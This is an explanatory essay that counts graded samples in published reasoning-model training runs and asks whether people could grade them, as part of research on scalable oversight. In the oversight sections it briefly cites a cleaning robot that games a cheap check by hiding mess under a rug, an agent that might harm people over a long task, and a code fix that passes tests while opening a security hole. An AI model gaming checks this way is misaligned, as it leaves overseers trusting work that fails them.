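# How many graded samples reasoning models need, and whether people could grade them

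## How reasoning models are trained and what counts as a graded sample

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words of it, before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a very large corpus to continue text, has it attempt a task many times, gets a grade for each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first successes of this training method were OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

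A computer program usually grades attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and it can grade millions of them at little cost. Whether people could do the same depends on how many attempts need grading and how long a person takes to grade each one. Arguments about this can go wrong even before anyone estimates those numbers, because "sample" and "human-graded" each have several meanings.

### The training loop

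One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The training software draws a batch of prompts. A prompt is one task or question.
2. The current model makes several separate attempts at each prompt. One complete attempt, including the reasoning and any use of tools, is a rollout, and the number of rollouts for the same prompt is the group size.
3. A program, another model or a person gives each rollout a number, its reward. A rollout together with its reward is a graded sample.
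4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group.
5. The algorithm changes the weights, which makes the above-average rollouts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. One such change is a training step.

The loop then repeats with the changed model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports that each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 graded samples per step and more than five million over the run that produced R1-Zero, the first version of the model. The number of steps or training problems therefore gives little idea of the grading load without the number of rollouts per question and how often the run returned to each problem. Lambert notes that this kind of training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

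Each pass needs new grades because the model has changed since the previous pass and writes new rollouts. Human graders therefore cannot grade the rollouts ahead of time and store the results.

### Comparing each grade with its group

The comparison in the fourth step most often follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for an earlier mathematics model. With the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers train a second network to predict how much reward the model can expect, and they judge each attempt against that prediction. GRPO does away with the second network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the relative score of rollout i, which the literature calls its advantage, is

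$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

where "mean" is the average of the group's G rewards and "std" is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around that average.

Take a group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right rollout scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Some software uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. Hugging Face, in its course on the method, gives 0.53 for a group of eight with four right, and on that convention the scores here would be ±0.87. The choice rescales the whole group alike.)

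If only one of the four is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The right rollout then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. With one success in sixteen, the score reaches +3.87. A blog post on the formula, *grpo loss* (2026), describes dividing by the standard deviation as a possible source of bias towards very easy and very hard questions, where the standard deviation is close to zero. Some variants of GRPO omit the division.

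Now suppose all four rollouts are right. The mean is 1, so every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and every score is exactly zero. The same happens when all four rollouts are wrong. The grades from such a group contribute nothing to the update, even though all four rollouts had to be graded. This happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, or when a model's outputs have become too alike, a common complaint about GRPO according to *RePO* (2025).

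This waste can be large. If a model solves a given problem one time in ten, there is about a 66% chance that every rollout in a group of four gets the same score, and about a 19% chance in a group of sixteen. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the chance is about 85% even in a group of sixteen. Reducing this waste is one reason to use large groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the more general reason that a GRPO score measures only how a rollout compares with others in its group, so developers often draw far more rollouts per prompt than with PPO.

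In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University discard uniform groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. When they added this "dynamic sampling" as the last of several changes, their model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) questions the benefit, arguing that on hard problems the technique mostly amplifies the push away from wrong answers and does little to strengthen the few right ones. The discarded rollouts still count as graded samples, because the software can only tell that a group is uniform after grading it.

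*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the model's probability of success. That is 3 when p is 50%, about 10 when p is 10%, and about 100 when p is 1%. The formula assumes that rollouts arrive one at a time, whereas the *DAPO* algorithm draws whole groups, so it indicates the scale of the waste rather than the exact count for an actual run. The paper also notes that published "steps" for runs with dynamic sampling are learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of that, for example five times as many.

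### Where the grades come from

A grade can come from a program, a reward model, an AI judge or a person.

A grade given by a program is called a verifiable reward. Lambert gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, the program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer equals 77. For code, the program runs the model's solution against unit tests (small checks with known correct outputs) and typically gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. The grading itself requires no judgement beyond what went into preparing the answer or the tests.

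Developers train a reward model on labelled examples to predict the grade that a person or another trusted grader would give. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer, perhaps with a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Developers often use the two in sequence, with an AI judge labelling the examples used to train a reward model. For general requests with no correct answer, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. To label each pair, DeepSeek prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, four times to choose the better response. DeepSeek presents this reward model as a way to capture human preferences, but its description doesn't mention any human judgments of those pairs.

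Finally, a person can read the rollout and grade it.

### Three things that "human-graded" can mean

"Human-graded training" can mean three arrangements. In the plainest, a person grades every sample the model learns from, and the unambiguous name for this is "directly human-graded training". In the second, a person writes the answer key, tests or rubric for each task, and a program or an AI judge applies it to every rollout. In the third, a person labels a set of examples, developers train a reward model on them, and the reward model grades the rollouts during the run.

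The three grading methods need very different amounts of human work. A modest run with 1,000 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and ten passes over the data would produce 160,000 graded samples. If people graded every sample directly, they would make 160,000 judgements. If they wrote answer keys instead, they would write 1,000, and that number would stay the same if the developer doubled the rollouts per prompt or the number of passes. The labelling work for a reward model depends on how many examples it needs to become accurate. The length of the run hardly matters, at least until the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and the developer has to buy new labels.

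Existing runs that involve people mostly fall under the second and third senses. The *DAPO* training set holds about 17,000 competition problems with integer answers, which the researchers collected by web scraping and manual annotation. This took human work for each task but none for each rollout. The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) sounds like direct grading but normally refers to the reward-model arrangement, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out. So a claim that human-graded training is impossible may be true only of direct grading, and a claim that it already happens may be true only of the other two senses.

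### Why anyone would want a person's grade

One reason to use people as graders, even though programs are so much cheaper, is that many tasks have no answer to check. A unit test can't check whether a negotiating position is good, for example. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls such tasks "fuzzy" and names diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI safety research among them.

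The other reason concerns the model's conduct, since an outcome check looks only at the end of a rollout and ignores how the model got there. DeepSeek said that R1-Zero's reward on reasoning problems depended on the final answer and, to a small extent, its format, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. That seems harmless for a mathematics problem, but for an agent that sends messages, edits files or spends money over several hours, it leaves out much of what people care about. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, gave the example of whether a human was harmed in the course of the agent's long trajectory. People can run code to see whether it works, but they would not want to find out about harm by letting it happen.

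A commenter on a 2024 forum post about overseeing AI systems, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, describes an AI that fixes a bug in a code base and submits the change for review. The tests may pass even though the change opens a security hole. To grade the work properly, the reviewer needs to understand some of the code base, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, and may have to read the whole record of what the AI did.

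A person's grade is still only a proxy for the truth, because people tire, run short of time and favour long answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that paid knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots, so a buyer may pay human rates for an AI's grade. The case for human grading is that people can notice things nobody thought to write into a test, though a tired person with two minutes per rollout may miss them.

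### Too hard to grade, or too much to grade

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for two different problems in supervising capable AI systems. In the first, human graders couldn't tell good work from bad however much time they had. In the second, a person could grade any given piece of work, but there is far too much of it for people to grade.

Scalable oversight first referred to the problem of having too little time to evaluate every training example fully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. They don't have time to do that for every training example, so they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained this way can do well by pushing the mess under the rug. By 2022,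 *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which makes the difficulty of judging the work the central problem.

In the forum post just mentioned, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected to that emphasis. Shlegeris (2024) argues that the more central case is one in which AI systems take a great many actions, each of which people could understand if they investigated for long enough, but investigating every action for that long would be too expensive. A developer therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault the overseers can catch. He grants that if checking one action would cost more than the whole AI project, it makes no difference whether one calls the check impossible or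 merely too expensive. But he finds it implausible that the first AI systems with transformative effects, which he expects to be not much smarter than people, will act that subtly. He offers no measurements to support this judgement. Ye and Benton cite Shlegeris for the distinction between impossible and expensive oversight, and say their own experiments address limits on the quantity of oversight. They include two situations under such limits, one where fully evaluating each output takes too long and one where only a small group of people is good enough to do it.

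It isn't always obvious whether a task is hard to grade because it takes too long or because people couldn't judge it even with more time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in discussing superhuman AI, describes a legal contract several thousand pages long that expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. The obstacle there is time, since lawyers do read long contracts. The same document has a better candidate for true difficulty, an AI that acts on a statistical pattern in a large dataset that can't be described briefly in words. More reading time might not help a grader there at all. AI help can also change which tasks people can grade. A second AI could point to a suspect clause of a few lines in the contract, which a lawyer can judge quickly. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard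 questions than either the people or the assistant alone.

When people can grade the work, feasibility depends on how many grades are needed and how long each one takes. If a careful grade takes an hour, one step of the R1-Zero run, with its 512 samples, would take 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks for one person. Shlegeris distinguishes this throughput problem from the latency problem of grades arriving too late. More graders increase throughput, but they reduce latency only up to a point, because training has to wait for the grades before the model can produce its next rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 steps, so the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero took 650 rounds. Even with 8,192 people grading at once, an hour per grade would add 650 hours of waiting, or about 27 days.

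Both calculations assume a fixed number of samples, an assumption Shlegeris thinks people make too often. If larger models learn more from each grade, it may be best to collect far fewer grades and spend much more time on each. With 100,000 hours of grading time, graders could spend 72 seconds on each sample in a run of five million, or ten hours on each in a run of 10,000.

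## Counting the graded samples in a training run

Developers who publish their training settings usually give the three numbers that a count of graded samples requires:

$$\text{graded samples} = \text{training steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{group size}$$

The arithmetic is simple, but developers use "step" and "batch" to mean different things, and misreading them can change the total number of graded samples by a factor of 16.

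### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The settings that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero give 10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 graded samples, or about 5.3 million.

A reader could get a much larger number from the same paragraph of DeepSeek's report. The model wrote its rollouts in rounds of 8,192, and anyone who took a "step" to mean one round would arrive at 10,400 × 8,192, or about 85 million. But a caption in *DeepSeek-R1* defines a step as a single update of the model, and each round supplied 16 updates with 512 different samples each, so counting updates counts every sample once. (GRPO also allows several updates on the same rollouts. For a run that does this, multiplying updates by batch size would count the same grades repeatedly, and one should count rounds of generation instead.)

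DeepSeek also states that the run lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes over the training questions. On the 85 million reading, each step would have used 512 questions, and 1.6 epochs would imply a collection of about 3.3 million questions. That is about 40 times too many, since DeepSeek's data table lists 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

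The running time also suggests that each round of 8,192 answers was used for 16 steps. The run took about 198 hours, or 68.5 seconds per step. In January 2025, Ege Erdil wrote in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second for each request (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, and one at R1-Zero's initial limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. The model could hardly have finished 8,192 answers every 68.5 seconds, but it had about 18 minutes if each round was used for 16 steps.

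The smaller reading doesn't fit the data table exactly either. At 32 questions per step, the run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats. If that was 1.6 epochs, the collection held 208,000 questions, which is 2.6 times the 80,000 in the table. DeepSeek also mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems, but with those included the run would still come to 3.8 epochs. The table has 66,000 general questions too, but DeepSeek describes these as data for R1, and adding them would still leave the total below 208,000. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the one in the table, or one of the published numbers may be wrong. If the step count is wrong, 1.6 passes over 80,000 questions at 16 rollouts each would give about 2 million samples. The 5.3 million figure has better support, because DeepSeek states the steps and the batch size directly, but the mismatch leaves it uncertain by a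 factor of two or three.

### R1 and Phi-4-reasoning

R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, went through two stages of reinforcement learning of its own. The first again used 512 samples per step, but DeepSeek's list of settings for that stage doesn't include the number of steps. The second ran for 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings. If that includes the batch size, the second stage used 1,700 × 512 = 870,400 graded samples. Only the last 400 steps included general requests and rewards from DeepSeek's reward models, so at most 204,800 samples got a grade meant to stand in for human preferences. The number is probably lower, because the stage mixed general requests with reasoning problems.

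The running time gives a rough estimate of the total for both stages. DeepSeek trained R1 in about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs as R1-Zero. At R1-Zero's average pace, that would be about 4,200 steps and 2.2 million samples. The actual number may well be smaller, because R1 started from a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and long answers take more time to generate.

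In an appendix, DeepSeek gives the computing time for each part of the project and prices it at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million samples therefore took about 68 seconds of one GPU's time and cost just under 4 cents, which includes writing the answer, grading it and updating the model. The table leaves out the training of DeepSeek-V3, the model both runs started from.

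Microsoft used a much smaller reinforcement learning run for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and trained Phi-4-reasoning itself only on example answers. A later issue of the same Epoch AI newsletter, citing Microsoft's report, describes a run of 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each. That makes 90 × 64 × 8 = 46,080 graded samples, less than a hundredth of R1-Zero's count. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also mentions reinforcement learning on 6,400 problems, which at 64 per step would be 100 steps and 51,200 samples, so the total is uncertain by about a tenth.

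46,000 grades may not be enough to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, because Microsoft had already trained Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million worked answers before reinforcement learning, with reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4 learned by imitation much of what R1-Zero had to find by trial and error. The reinforcement learning also covered only mathematics.

### An estimate that was 100 times too high

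DeepSeek's first account of R1, in January 2025, did not include the batch size. To check whether DeepSeek had understated its costs, Erdil tried to estimate the computing cost of the reinforcement learning from what the company had published. He read about 8,000 steps and an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens off the charts. He took the number of questions per step (1,024) and rollouts per question (64) from an earlier DeepSeek project. He called these borrowed figures the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation and said that 512 questions per step would also be quite plausible.

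His assumptions imply 8,000 × 1,024 × 64, or about 524 million graded samples. He then multiplied by the length of each answer, by the 37 billion parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and by eight arithmetic operations per parameter:

$$524\text{ million} \times 4{,}000 \times 37\text{ billion} \times 8 \approx 6 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

If the GPUs ran as efficiently as they did when DeepSeek trained V3, this would cost about $1 million. Erdil thought that figure was about equally likely to be too high or too low, and he used it as his estimate for all the training that turned V3 into R1.

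The settings DeepSeek later disclosed imply about 100 times fewer samples than Erdil estimated. He assumed 65,536 samples per step, whereas DeepSeek used 512, but he slightly underestimated the number of steps. His cost estimate was much closer, at five times DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero and 3.4 times its figure for the whole project.

Erdil's cost estimate was roughly right because a second error offset most of the first. His numbers work out to about 0.2 cents per sample, while the disclosed numbers work out to 3.8 cents, roughly 20 times as much. If he had known the true number of samples, his formula would have given about 6 × 10²¹ operations and a cost of only $10,000.

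Most of the second error must lie in his assumptions about answer length and hardware efficiency. He estimated that the GPUs ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed when DeepSeek trained V3, and he considered a rate of around 5% unrealistically low for reinforcement learning. With the disclosed sample count, his average of 4,000 tokens per answer and his figure for the chips' top speed, the rate comes out at about 1%. Longer answers probably explain part of this difference. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and the answers then became much longer. The rest is presumably time that the GPUs spent idle or working slowly, for example while a few very long answers finished.

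Erdil wanted to estimate the cost, and his method did that tolerably well. But anyone who had planned human grading from the same assumptions would have budgeted for 100 times too many grades, and the fairly accurate cost estimate would not have revealed the error. Epoch AI's later article repeated his estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations and the two trillion tokens it was based on, and suggested R1 as a possible baseline for guessing how much computing OpenAI had used to train o1.

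### Why computing power is a poor guide to the number of samples

Dividing a training run's total computing power by the computing power each sample takes gives the number of graded samples. The amount per sample depends on the size of the model, the length of its answers and the efficiency of the software, and all three vary widely.

A model's size alone can be a very poor guide to how many graded samples its training uses. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with 1.48 billion parameters for up to 3,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, which makes up to 3.07 million graded samples in a single run. R1-Zero's training used less than twice as many, though it applies 25 times as many parameters to each token.

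*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it trained two models of different sizes on 102,400 graded samples each, using the same type of GPU. The tasks had very long inputs. The four-billion-parameter model took about 352 GPU-hours, and the eight-billion-parameter model took about 800. A third model, which had 30 billion parameters but used only about three billion for each token, took about 448 GPU-hours for half as many samples.

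The computing needed to produce the same samples can also fall within a single project. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) reports that one pass over the training questions first took 14 days on nine machines. After the institute's engineers improved the software, a pass took seven days on five machines. That reduced the computing from 126 machine-days to 35, a factor of 3.6, with no change in the number of answers to grade.

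A given level of performance doesn't require a fixed amount of computing either. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a model with four billion parameters reached the same mathematics score in 370 GPU-hours of training instead of 726 when researchers steered training towards problems that the model solved some of the time. So although Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA used 140,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, more than R1-Zero's 101,000, NVIDIA's run may have involved far fewer graded samples.

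### Other runs that allow a count

Several other open reports from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to count the graded samples in at least one part of a model's training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is the simplest case because it states the maximum number of "episodes", the Allen Institute's word for rollouts, so no multiplication is needed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives NVIDIA's settings for a stage that trained the model to reason about charts, documents and other images, with 114 updates on one set of problems and 20 on another. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a small trial run that Prime Intellect used to check its web-search tasks. The other two sources, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) and *EchoRL* (2026), are research papers on training methods.

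| Source | Run | Steps × prompts × group size | Graded samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 1.48-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 3,000 × 128 × 8 | up to 3,072,000 |
| *EchoRL* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 700 × 128 × 8 | 716,800 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Image-reasoning stage only | 134 × 256 × 16 | 548,864 |
| *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* | Mathematics | 559 × 32 × 16 | 286,208 |
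| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 13-billion-parameter model | Total stated directly | up to 200,000 |
| *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* | Coding | 270 × 32 × 16 | 138,240 |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering* | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each | 100 × 128 × 8 | 102,400 |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 7-billion-parameter model | Total stated directly | up to 100,000 |
| *INTELLECT-3* | Web-search trial run | 122 × 32 × 16 | 62,464 |
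| *Beyond Reward Engineering* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 × 128 × 8 | 51,200 |

Most of these are research runs on small models, and the NVIDIA entry covers only one of several stages, so we can't use the table to estimate how many graded samples the largest recent models needed. Even among fairly small models, the number of graded samples in published runs varies by a factor of 60.

Two entries depend on what the developer meant by "batch". The *EchoRL* count is based on reading its batch of 128 as 128 prompts. If the batch was 128 rollouts, the total drops to 89,600. Prime Intellect gives a "total batch size" of 512 with groups of 16 for the web-search trial, which is counted here as 512 rollouts from 32 prompts.

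The same ambiguity matters much more for a large model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a global batch size of 8,192, "with each sample generating 16 rollouts". If the batch size counts rollouts, the run would need 650 steps to match R1-Zero's total. If it counts prompts, each step uses 131,072 graded samples, and the run would pass that total in its 41st step.

Software can also change the batch size by accident. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), some runs were set to use 256 prompts per round, but the programs that generated the answers worked only in full batches and rounded this up to 288. With four rollouts per prompt, each round produced 1,152 samples instead of 1,024, an error that matters little compared with the others.

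### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts the samples in the batches that update the model. A developer usually has to grade more than that.

**Discarded groups.** The formula doesn't count the groups that dynamic sampling discards after grading because all their samples got the same grade. A run that uses dynamic sampling can therefore need several times as many grades as the formula gives, depending on whether the published batch size is counted before or after filtering. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* specifies that its batch sizes are counted before filtering. *Prompt replay* (2026) tries to reduce the waste by reusing questions that the model recently got right between 25% and 75% of the time.

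Some runs also discard groups that finish late. Many developers let the model write new answers while its weights are still changing, so by the time a slow group is complete, the version of the model that began it may be several versions out of date. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), some of the five runs drop groups that fall too far behind. If human graders caused the delay, a developer could pay for grades and then discard them.

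Developers often test their problems on a model before a run starts, to remove those that are too easy. For *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect had small models attempt each mathematics and coding problem eight times and each science and logic problem 16 times. There were 21,200 problems in mathematics, 8,600 in coding, 29,300 in science and 11,600 in logic, so this took about 893,000 graded attempts, none of which were used to train INTELLECT-3. If people did the grading, they would have to grade more attempts for this preparation alone than for most of the runs in the table. A developer could avoid much of this grading by asking people to estimate each problem's difficulty, though their estimates might not match how hard the problems are for a model.

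**Several checks per rollout.** One reward can combine many checks. Prime Intellect runs up to 15 tests on each coding answer. In mathematics, it has a model recheck every answer that a program marks wrong, because the program rejects a noticeable share of correct ones. Microsoft's reward for Phi-4-reasoning-plus depends on the answer's correctness, length, format and repetition. A person replacing this grader would only have to judge correctness, since software can measure the rest. On a long task with tools, a person might have to make several judgements per sample, and the number of samples would then understate the work.

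**Experiments and failed runs.** A published count normally covers only the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure excludes its earlier experiments with a smaller model on other GPUs. Prime Intellect reports that training INTELLECT-3, including several comparison experiments, took two months on 512 GPUs. R1-Zero's final run took eight days on the same number. Epoch AI wrote in a later article that the experiments behind a reasoning model might cost far more than the final run, and that even relatively open developers had released no figures on them. A developer who relied on human graders would have to pay them to grade these experiments too, or use a cheaper grader and hope that the results carried over.

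The count for one training stage can leave out graded samples used in other stages or to train other models. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with three successive stages of reinforcement learning: one on many kinds of checkable task, one on software engineering and one on human preferences. The image-reasoning stage in the table also started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, some of them with reinforcement learning, and then trained the main model to imitate them. Any grades used to train the teachers count toward the final model's total, but they don't appear in its own step count.

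The rule would also overcount in that imitation stage. The main model writes one answer to each of 1,024 prompts per batch, and the teachers compute how likely they would have been to write each token. Multiplying steps by batch size would count these answers as graded samples, even though nobody had to decide whether any of them was good.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of steps, batch sizes or group sizes used to train their reasoning models, so this arithmetic is impossible for the most capable systems. OpenAI's o3 announcement included a chart from which Epoch AI inferred that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, but OpenAI gave no absolute amount for either model. Any sample count for a closed model therefore depends on an assumed batch size, which is where Erdil's estimate went wrong.

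## How fast reinforcement learning has grown, and whether the number of samples grew with it

Some developers that don't disclose their batch sizes have hinted at how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning. These hints suggest that the amount grew very fast between late 2024 and late 2025. The number of graded samples may have grown much more slowly, because developers can also use extra computing power for longer rollouts or larger models.

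### The growth in computing power

OpenAI's announcement of o3 included a chart of AIME scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The chart shows the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered. Epoch AI takes it to mean reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. If the axis covered all training, a model with so little compute could hardly have solved these problems.

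In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept multiplying reinforcement learning by ten every three to five months, its growth would have to slow within about a year. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the training budget, a developer can multiply it by ten without spending much more overall. Once it is a large part, it can only grow as fast as the whole budget, which Epoch AI put at about four times a year. The forecast assumed that reinforcement learning was less than a factor of 1,000 below the largest training runs. Similarly, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that all developers were still spending little on this stage and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

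Later statements usually compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text. Several come from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, and one comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the industry analysts Patel and Kourabi, gives a general impression of the leading companies. The weakest source is Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency blog post that reports a disclosure by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the information, "estimated" means an outsider worked it out, and "claimed" means someone asserted it without figures to check.

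| Date | Model or developer | Compute for reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pre-training | GPU-hours disclosed; share given by Khatri and colleagues |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1 | Disclosed on a chart without absolute amounts |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of pre-training | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Under 0.01% of pre-training | Estimated by Epoch AI |
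| June 2025 | Leading developers | Generally small beside pre-training | Claimed by Patel and Kourabi |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | About equal to pre-training | Disclosed on a launch chart, which Ord reproduces |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | 10 times o3 | Estimated by Ord from benchmark results |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Probably not far below pre-training | Estimated by Ord |
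| May 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | More than pre-training of its base model | Claimed by Digital Applied, citing Cursor |

The figure for R1-Zero is well below the 20% that Epoch AI gave for R1, because Epoch AI relied on Erdil's early cost estimate.

If xAI's chart is accurate, at least one developer reached Epoch AI's limit three months after o3 came out, and by Ord's estimate the others were close to it by the end of the year. The Cursor report adds little, since a company that starts from a small enough base model can exceed that model's pre-training compute without using much compute.

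It is less clear whether growth then slowed to about four times a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the companies were "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning, which suggests that growth continued but not how fast. The arithmetic favours a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by a larger factor than the last. In Ord's example, a developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds only about 9% to its total. A developer that has already reached 100% and multiplies by ten again needs 5.5 times its previous total.

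Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether one counts GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that spent equal GPU-hours on the two stages would do half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

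### From compute to samples

The number of samples follows from two quantities:

$$\text{samples} = \frac{\text{total compute}}{\text{compute per rollout}}$$

A common way to estimate the compute per rollout is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters the model uses and the number of tokens it writes. Epoch AI did this for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion parameters, and guessed that each answer was 10,000 tokens long. That gives 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per rollout, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ for the run's 46,080 rollouts.

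Suppose a developer trains on one million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. For the next model, of the same size, the developer has ten times the compute and can afford 100 billion tokens. If the tasks are now harder and each rollout takes 100,000 tokens, the developer gets

$$\frac{100\text{ billion}}{100{,}000} = 1\text{ million rollouts}$$

which is the same number as before. People grading this run would give as many grades as for the first one, but each grade would cover ten times as much text. If the new model also used twice as many parameters per token, the number of rollouts would fall to 500,000.

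Rollouts can also lengthen within a single run. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of samples so far, total tokens grow with the square of the number of samples, so extending such a run to 100 times as much compute would yield only ten times as many samples.

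### Poor returns and larger groups

Reinforcement learning seems to need a great deal of extra compute for each further improvement, which is one reason to expect more samples. Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the AIME score rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer. Inference compute grows mainly as the model writes longer reasoning. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the one for reinforcement learning is half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3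 agrees fairly well, since the score rose from 26% to 88% as compute increased about 10,000 times.

If rollouts stayed the same length, 10,000 times the compute would produce 10,000 times as many samples. Starting from a run the size of R1-Zero's, that would be 53 billion. If rollouts lengthened as they did during R1-Zero's training, the number of samples would grow only a hundredfold, to about 530 million.

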